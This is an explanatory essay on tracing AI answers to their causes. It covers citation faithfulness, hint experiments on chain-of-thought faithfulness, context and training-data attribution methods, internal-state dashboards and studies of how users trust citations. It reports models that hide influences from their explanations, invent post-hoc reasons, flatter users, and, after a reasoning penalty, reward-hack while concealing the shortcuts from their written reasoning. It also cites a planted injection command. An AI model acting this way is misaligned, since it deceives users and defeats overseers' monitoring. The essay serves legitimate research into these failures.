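For many purposes, a reader doesn't need to know how the model got its answer. A buyer who finds the Alder's weight on the linked page has confirmed it, whether or not the model took the figure from there. People also often recall a date first and then look up a reference for it.

Checking an answer against its cited page works when the claim is specific, the page states it plainly and the reader can judge whether the page is reliable. Wallat and colleagues point out that legal and medical documents are often too complex for such a simple check. A patient who can't tell whether a study supports a drug recommendation may assume from the link that the model based its advice on the study, which is false if the citation is unfaithful.

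Faithfulness also matters when the reader wants to know why the assistant chose one product over another, because a correct link to a magazine's review wouldn't show that the shop prefers brands it can repair.

A model that chooses its answer before searching may also look only for pages that support that answer. Each citation could then be correct even though the answer leaves out a test in which the Alder did badly. If the model had read the tests before choosing, the bad result could have changed its recommendation.

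## Can a model report what influenced its answer?

Instead of studying the links, the buyer in the first section's fictional example could ask the assistant why it chose the Alder. Suppose it replies that the Alder is light, copes well with pet hair and suits a small flat. All of this may be true, but the reply leaves out the biggest influence on the choice, which was the operator's line about brands it can repair.

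*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between plausible and faithful self-explanations. A self-explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or if it resembles the reasons a person would give. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The reply about the Alder is plausible but at best partly faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. It can read the operator's line in its context and could mention it, but the context doesn't show how much the line affected the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Because models tend to agree with users, a buyer who asks "Was it because of the dog?" may get a yes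 whether or not the dog affected the answer.

### Planting a known influence

Researchers usually don't know what really influenced an answer, so they plant an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
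3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

This is the counterfactual test with an item the researcher controls. Young ran each version only once, so a few answers may have switched for other reasons. Setting the output's randomness to zero made this less likely, but the same input can still produce different answers.

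The method dates to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added cues to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by an expert. According to Young, the cues systematically affected the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

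Young also describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Influences that improve an answer may therefore be the least likely to appear in its explanation.

### Where the hint appeared

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions from two standard academic tests. The models followed a hint in 10,506 cases. Young searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

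| Hint found in the reasoning? | Hint found in the answer? | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen a sign of the hint in about 33% of cases, compared with about 88% for someone who also read the reasoning.

The type of hint made a large difference:

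| Hint | What it conveyed | Cases | Found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,538 | 55.4% |
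| Visual pattern | No message, but the hinted option always came first | 186 | 40.9% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,037 | 38.7% |

The professor appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of the sycophancy cases, and in neither in 2.4%. This may be because people often cite experts to support an answer but rarely cite a stolen answer key.

Results varied even more between models than between hints. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and exceeded 80% for five of the twelve models. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Young found the hint in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. A model can have a low share without being open about its influences. Seed-1.6-Flash had a share of 32.6%, but in about 40% of its cases the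 hint appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

### Bare letters and invented reasons

Young also read more than 60 of the cases closely. Among the models with the largest gaps, the most common pattern was a single-letter answer. The prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer, so a bare "C" followed the instructions but left no room to acknowledge anything. The 55.4% is therefore a poor estimate for an assistant that writes several paragraphs about vacuum cleaners. Young doesn't give a separate figure for answers that included reasons.

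The few longer answers that Young describes are more relevant to ordinary users. One from Step-3.5-Flash cited "the provided answer key" but didn't mention that the key came from unauthorised access. In another, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters. Its reasoning had found support for option B, but the hint pointed to D. In its answer, the model defended D by arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. This argument had not appeared in its reasoning.

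It is the same post-rationalisation that can produce an unfaithful citation, except that the model attaches a reason instead of a link. A reader without medical training would see a tidy explanation and have no cause to suspect a hint. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the more open models in the study, and in 23.7% of its cases the hint appeared only in the reasoning.

A model can acknowledge an influence and still be swayed by it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the professor's wrong suggestion on 328 of the 498 questions. But a user who learns that the answer is based on a professor's opinion can at least ask whether the professor is right.

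Young suspects that the gap between reasoning and answers comes from training that rewards correct answers, which gives a model no incentive to repeat in its answer what it acknowledged in its reasoning. The study didn't test this explanation.

### What counts as an acknowledgement?

For the sycophancy hint, Young's word search looked for "professor", "expert" or "authority". Young calls the method conservative because it would miss a paraphrase such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable".

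The search could also count acknowledgements that weren't there. Its lists included "consistent" for the consistency hint, "source" for metadata and "sequence" for the visual pattern, which all appear in ordinary scientific reasoning. Because the reasoning texts typically ran to thousands of tokens while many answers were one letter long, accidental matches would occur mostly in the reasoning and raise the 55.4% figure. About 6.5% of responses also hit a length limit, which may have cut off part of the answer, but Young estimates that this changed the overall figures by at most about 3 percentage points.

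*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of judging whether the reasoning text was faithful in 10,276 of these cases, excluding those with the visual pattern hint. A list of 38 search patterns classed 74.4% of the texts as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the texts that matched no pattern raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone, judging every case, classed 69.7% as faithful.

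The gap was much wider for some models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. For the sycophancy hint, the rates across all models were 97.3% with the patterns and panel and 53.9% with Claude.

Much of the disagreement was over texts in which the model mentions that a professor suggested B, then reports reaching B through its own analysis of the chemistry. The search patterns counted these texts as faithful because they mention the professor, while Claude counted them as unfaithful because they don't present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Young thinks both readings are defensible.

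The mention of the professor may be enough for a user, since it shows that somebody suggested the answer. The model's report of a separate analysis could still mislead them. The model chose a different option when the prompt didn't mention a professor, so its analysis was probably less independent than it sounds.

The choice of judge may also help explain why Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 (74.8% as judged by Claude) is almost twice Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies. No people labelled the 10,276 cases, so the three methods can't be compared with human judgment. A claim that a model's reasoning is "70% faithful" is hard to interpret without knowing how faithfulness was defined.

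### How much of the reasoning do users see?

Young could read the reasoning of all twelve models, but people who use the best-known assistants usually can't. As of July 2026, the services that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer to developers either hide the reasoning entirely or return a heavily shortened summary, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). A shop that builds its assistant on one of these services therefore can't show its customers the full reasoning. Users of OpenAI's own products also get a summary at most. Whoever runs an open-weight model can display all of its reasoning.

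A summary of an assistant's reasoning can leave out the sentence that matters. If the assistant compares suction, noise and price, then picks the Alder because the shop prefers brands it can repair, the summary might read "Compared suction, noise and price", which is accurate but omits the reason for the choice. Panfilov and colleagues found that the full reasoning was more detailed than the summaries and sometimes contained personal information that the user hadn't typed and that came from the assistant's memory.

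Young's 88% figure therefore doesn't apply to someone who sees only a summary. If, for illustration, summaries kept half of the acknowledgements in the reasoning, their readers would learn of the hint in about 44% of cases. Young tested no proprietary models, so the experiments don't show the real figure.

### A penalty that made reasoning less open

Training can make even the full text of a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means using a trick to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

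According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The reasoning left out 11.2% of the shortcuts the model took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

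In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept writing about its shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs. The run with the penalty was small and wasn't part of any product. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

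The experiment tested only shortcuts, but a similar penalty could presumably affect how a model reports operators' instructions too. A company that showed reasoning to customers would have a reason to remove embarrassing passages. If it did this by penalising any mention of the shop's preferences, the model might learn to follow them without saying so. Even at the end of Google's run, though, the model mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning.

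### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how hint experiments use the word "unfaithful". A model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal values, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. In their view, reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful because they left out a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then replaced these texts with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one test, in about 60%. In those cases, the answer depended on the reasoning.

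They also sampled many replies to the same question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 replies, this chance was close to 90% for one model when the hint came from a professor, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. Sampling more replies made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

The 90% looks less impressive for a user, who normally reads one reply. If each reply had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention. Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that the reasoning often helps produce the answer, but it can do that without revealing the shop's preference, which is what the buyer wants to know about.

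A more practical defence is that reasoning text can be useful even if it is unreliable. Young attributes this position to researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and thinks the 12-model study supports it.

Young's figures allow a rough estimate of how useful the text is. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that there is or isn't a hidden influence, and suppose that a model never mentions an influence that doesn't exist. The hint was missing from about 67% of the answers, so after reading an answer with no sign of one, the user should lower the probability from 50% to

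0.67 / (0.67 + 1) ≈ 40%.

The hint was missing from both the reasoning and the answer in about 12% of cases. A user who reads both and finds nothing should lower the probability to

0.12 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 11%.

By this estimate, access to the full reasoning is very useful. But the word search may have made the reasoning look more open than it was, and most of Young's hints were blatant statements about which option to choose. A shop's preference for repairable brands is subtler, and the shop may also have told the model to keep it confidential. Finding no trace of that preference in the reasoning would therefore be less reassuring than one would expect from the 11% figure.

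## How else can an answer be traced to its causes?

An investigator who distrusts a model's explanation of its answer can look for the causes in other ways. The most direct is a counterfactual test, in which the investigator deletes part of the context and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Other methods search the training data or examine the numbers the model computes as it produces the answer.

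### Deleting one source at a time

The simplest form of the test, leave-one-out, deletes each source in turn, whether that is a document, a sentence or even a word. As Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain in *ContextCite*, the software keeps the original answer fixed and computes its probability without the deleted source. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, but it must process the remaining context again each time, so 98 sentences take 98 extra runs.

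Leave-one-out can miss the influence of sources that repeat one another, as with the two blogs that carried the same test result. Suppose two pages say that the Alder weighs 4 kg, and the assistant gives that weight. The probability of this answer is 0.9 with both pages in the context, 0.9 with either one alone, and 0.1 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each page a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting that page alone but not of deleting both.

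An alternative is to remove the pages one after another, in every possible order, and average the drops each page causes. This average is called the page's Shapley value.

| Order of removal | Drop when page A goes | Drop when page B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, the full difference that the pages make together. Each 0.4 is a share of the credit and doesn't predict the effect of deleting one page. If ten pages gave the weight, each would get only 0.08, so when many pages repeat a fact, each one can look unimportant.

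A buyer who wonders whether one seller's page changed the recommendation needs the leave-one-out score. Someone dividing payment among publishers would want each source's share of the credit, and *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes scores of this kind for AI search.

Duplicates are common even within a single document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in long documents and found copies of 59 of them elsewhere in the same document. Web searches probably return even more duplicates, because sites copy from one another.

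### Doing it with fewer runs

Exact Shapley values require running the model on every possible subset of the sources, which takes 4 runs for two sources and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore samples about ten subsets per source when there are too many to test all of them.

ContextCite also uses random subsets:

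1. Keep or delete each source at random, with equal chances.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer from what is left.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sources were present. The weight on each source is its score.

Before the fit, ContextCite converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), because a straight line could otherwise predict probabilities above 1 or below 0. It then fits the line with LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and it is why 32 runs were enough for one example with 98 sentences.

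For the two pages about the Alder's weight, this approach would detect the influence that leave-one-out misses. If it tested all four combinations and skipped the LASSO step, both pages would get the same positive weight. But a linear model can't represent the fact that either page is enough on its own. It would predict a probability of about 0.96 with both pages, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, when the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

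Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, a method that makes the process require much less computation. As a model generates text, it computes attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token. Some sets of these weights predict the effect of deletions better than others, and AT2 learns which ones to rely on. This training takes about 64,000 runs but is needed only once per model.

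| Method | Extra runs for an answer based on 98 sentences |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 98 |
| Shapley values, all subsets | about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Shapley values, ten subsets per sentence | 980 |
| ContextCite | 32 |
| AT2, after training | less than the time of one run |

In tests on small open models, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model for every answer. It can also trace an answer to sentences in the model's chain of thought. That could help with the hint experiments, where a word search can find "professor" in the reasoning but can't show whether the sentence containing it affected the answer.

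Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that depends only on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Unlike most shortcuts, theirs has a mathematical guarantee, provided that the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out. They have tried it only on a model with one billion parameters. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out would give the two pages about the Alder's weight a score of zero each.

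### What the scores get right

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on three open models. In one test, they deleted random groups of sources and checked how well each method's scores ranked the effects, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On three main datasets, ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97. AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for leave-one-out from *AttriBoT* (2024), scored between 0.75 and 0.94, and TokenShapley scored between 0.11 and 0.56. This test favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its scores to the same kind of deletions.

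These methods work less well when the model has already learned a page's content in training. If the model can give the Alder's weight without a page that lists it, deleting that page changes the answer little, and the page gets a low score. A reader can't tell from that score whether the page was irrelevant or repeated what the model had already learned.

To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained the models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models passages from those documents mixed with passages from documents the models hadn't seen, and checked whether the scores could separate the two. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%.

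Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh, because a page that made no difference should get a low score under the counterfactual definition. Their labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model relied on its memory of it. But they are right that a system that discards low-scoring pages could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

The methods look more promising for hidden instructions, which a model can't have learned in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious commands in the context, some as blunt as "Ignore all previous instructions". ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A shop could run the same analysis on its system prompt and its customers' stored memories. A mild preference for repairable brands in those texts would probably be harder to detect than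 a command that takes over the answer.

The buyer can't run ContextCite or AT2 from a chat window, but the code for both is public, so an operator running an open model could offer customers the attribution scores.

### Estimating the effect of a training document

None of these methods can find an influence that came from training. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how the answer would change if one document had been missing from the training data, without training another model. For a training document z and an answer z′, the formula is

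influence of z on z′ = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient g lists, for every parameter, how quickly the loss on a text would change if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters. Multiplying g(z) by H⁻¹ estimates the direction the parameters would move if the document counted for slightly less in training. Multiplying by g(z′) then estimates how that movement would change the loss on the answer. A positive result means the answer would become less likely without the document.

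With a single parameter, the formula multiplies the two gradients and divides by the curvature. If the gradients are 3 and 0.4 and the curvature is 2, the influence is 3 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.6. If the other training documents constrained the parameter more, so that the curvature was 8, the influence would be only 0.15.

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing so. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the directions of the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller pieces for each layer of the model. The last two need an extra pass over the training data.

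The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested the estimates by training one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. When only the first model had learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether the influence scores were high for the removed sentences. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had learned.

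Earlier results for facts were mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study they cite, a keyword search found documents stating a fact more reliably than TrackStar did. These results don't prove the influence scores were wrong. A model might learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland partly from texts that mention the two together without stating the fact, and a keyword search finds text that supports an answer whether or not that text affected the answer.

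*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight. Checking the estimates by retraining models takes a lot of computing. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, or nearly eight months on a single one.

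In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) present a newer method. They adjust the model slightly towards a text it has generated, and slightly away from it, then measure which training documents the model predicts better or worse as a result. They report better results than earlier methods but still describe the general problem as open.

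The choice of method can also be abused. In a copyright dispute, for example, a company could try several methods and publish the result that attributed the least influence to the plaintiff's books. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this kind of selection and argues that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture.

### Searching for the same words

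OLMoTrace avoids these calculations by searching the training data for word-for-word matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models' training data. The largest of the three models it covered was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear verbatim in those documents. It keeps the stretches with many or unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. The developers sorted the training text in advance, much as words are sorted in a dictionary, so the search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer and needs no graphics processors.

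Ai2 offered OLMoTrace to the public in its online Playground, making it the clearest example here of tracing that ordinary users could try. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlights the phrase and shows documents that contain it, often with a link to the original web page. On average, an AI judge rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3.

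A document that matches part of an answer did not necessarily cause it. Hundreds of documents may contain the same phrase, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. The model might also have learned the fact from a document that words it differently, which OLMoTrace would miss. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

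Small changes in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared.

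Any provider that has its full training data could offer a similar tool, but outsiders can't build one for a model whose training data is secret. Downloading the model doesn't help, because the parameters don't include the documents. Influence functions also require the training data. A buyer who suspects that an assistant learned to favour the Alder from years of enthusiastic reviews therefore can't search the training data for those reviews unless the provider publishes it.

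### A dashboard of the model's guesses

Some influences appear in the model's internal state even when nobody can trace them to a document. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window that displays what the model seems to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

Chen and colleagues used probes to estimate users' characteristics from the internal state of a language model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. At each layer, the model represents a token as 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for instance that the user is over 64. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics. On conversations kept aside for testing,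 the best probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the characteristic.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers towards a different kind of user and compared the answers. They used a second set of probes because it controlled the model better. Another AI model could then tell which answer was meant for which user in 93–100% of test questions.

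When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed its internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A traveller who received that answer would have no reason to suspect that the model's estimate of their socioeconomic status had affected it.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' accuracy on artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Most participants were students or researchers, so the figures may not hold for the general public.

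The dashboard could be useful even when it was wrong about the user. One man saw that it had classed him as female, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour, often by changing a setting and asking for the answer again. When the same man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his requested ten-day trip to eight days. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, though some of them still preferred this to having the guesses hidden.

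### From the user's traits to the chatbot's

Later dashboards describe the chatbot instead of the user. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, predicted a chatbot's personality from its system prompt before anyone had talked to it. To find the internal pattern for a trait such as empathy, they instructed a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and took the difference between its average internal values in the two cases. By this measure, people designing their own chatbots misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Seeing the dashboard increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs.

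In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), the same three researchers updated the display after every message. They randomly assigned 246 people to see this live display, a fixed one based only on the system prompt, or no display. After chatting for ten minutes with an open 8-billion-parameter model, participants rated it on six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree).

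People with either display gave more accurate ratings than those with none, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). Ratings were also more accurate with the live display than with the fixed one, by a similar amount (d = 0.32). People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although their ratings were no better.

"Accurate" here means close to the display's own readings, so participants who could see the display had an advantage. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine many readings into one judgement, but remembering roughly what a chart showed would also have helped. One participant ignored the live display, judged the chatbot by its replies and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. This counted as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout the conversation, even though the researchers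 agree that the replies read as supportive. For someone seeking advice, the participant's judgement may have been better than the internal score.

The readings did track the traits in a separate test, where the researchers used system prompts calling for different levels of each trait. In conversation, messages designed to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. Either the messages had little effect on the model or the reading wasn't sensitive enough to detect the change. Low sensitivity would be a serious weakness in a tool meant to warn people about flattery.

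All three dashboards are research prototypes that run on open Llama models because they need access to the model's internal numbers. A customer using a closed assistant can't attach one. A dashboard also shows only the traits its designers chose to measure. The buyer might see that the shop's assistant was empathetic and respectful, but a preference for brands the shop can repair would appear only if somebody had built a probe for it.

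## Do source links make people check or only trust?

Users of a commercial assistant can't attach a dashboard to it, but they can open the links under its answer. Opening a link may reveal a mistake, but links may make an answer look well researched even if nobody opens them.

In most experiments on source links, people rate how much they trust an answer. That rating can rise as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it is a poor measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Few of the experiments measured that ability as well as trust.

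### The same answer with and without links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the text that Google's AI search had produced for nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. They ran the preregistered experiment in March and April 2024 with a sample meant to represent the US adult population, but only 9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults.

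Li and Aral randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions. One group of 814 saw the AI answers without links, and another of 785 saw the same answers with clickable links. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five. They also asked, on the same scale, whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

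| Change to the AI answer | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Replacing one link with an invalid one | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Adding coloured highlights for strong and weak support | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Highlighting only weak support instead of both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |

An increase of 0.09 is small, equivalent to slightly fewer than half of the participants raising one of their five ratings by one point. It is also less certain than the standard error suggests, because the main analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as independent although each person gave nine. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled people between the groups 500 times, about 3% of the shuffles produced a difference as large.

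Li and Aral found that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. For seven of the nine answers, they made a second version with one link replaced, using a broken link in five cases and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the links group saw three of the seven answers in this altered form. Given the margin of error, one bad link could have cancelled anywhere from none to about half of the trust gained by adding links. People might react more strongly if every link under an answer were bad, but the experiment didn't test this.

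One of the two remaining answers is a more striking example because Google's AI made the mistake itself. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, it included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the link could have seen the problem in the headline, yet inflation was one of only three topics on which adding links significantly raised trust.

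Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, with most of the extra time on the first few questions. But Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed bad links, and those shown one on their first question didn't report significantly lower trust. The researchers counted every click on the page, including those used to enter ratings, so their data don't show how many people opened a source.

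The highlights had a larger effect than the links. Green marked statements with a valid reference, and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green alone. People seem to have responded to the orange warnings. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange, then by the figures in the table, answers with both colours were trusted about as much as plain ones.

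### Citations borrowed from other questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The software searched Google for relevant pages to cite after the chatbot had written its answer, so the citations were unfaithful by design in Wallat and colleagues' sense. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it instead showed random links from other participants' questions.

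Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five wasn't significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust. Random citations scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, so they were 0.13 above no citation. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose even when citations were random, but 0.13 is barely larger than the standard error of the 0.39 and 0.27 estimates (0.09 for each).

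Part of the 0.27-point gap in trust between relevant and random citations probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups. The citations appeared as numbers in square brackets, and people saw the web address only if they held the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. In the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one, so there is no obvious reason why it should have reassured people less. For the checks alone to lower the average by 0.27, they would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by nearly 3 points, yet the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55.

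That average of 7.55 was no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations, so a random citation seems to have stopped raising ratings once somebody looked at it. More generally, people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means you stop monitoring them, so doubtful people check more. Checking may also have made people doubtful. Ding and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because they didn't assign anyone to check.

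Finding an irrelevant address also didn't make participants more suspicious for long. Their ratings of the next few answers showed no significant drop.

### How often people open the links

Outside experiments, people open cited sources even less often. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed 91,121 visits to Google result pages by 900 US adults in March 2025. When the page had an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, people clicked on a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

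The true figure may be a little above 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview. They also identified the Overviews by repeating the searches in April, by which time Google may have changed some of them. These problems probably did not cause them to miss many clicks.

People may see Overviews mostly on searches that need no further reading, which would explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in January and February 2026. A browser extension hid the Overviews from some of their 1,065 participants. On searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked on 0.61 unpaid links per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of 38%. In a later version of the analysis, Agarwal (2026) puts the drop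 at 39.8%. Participants were about equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they could see the Overviews.

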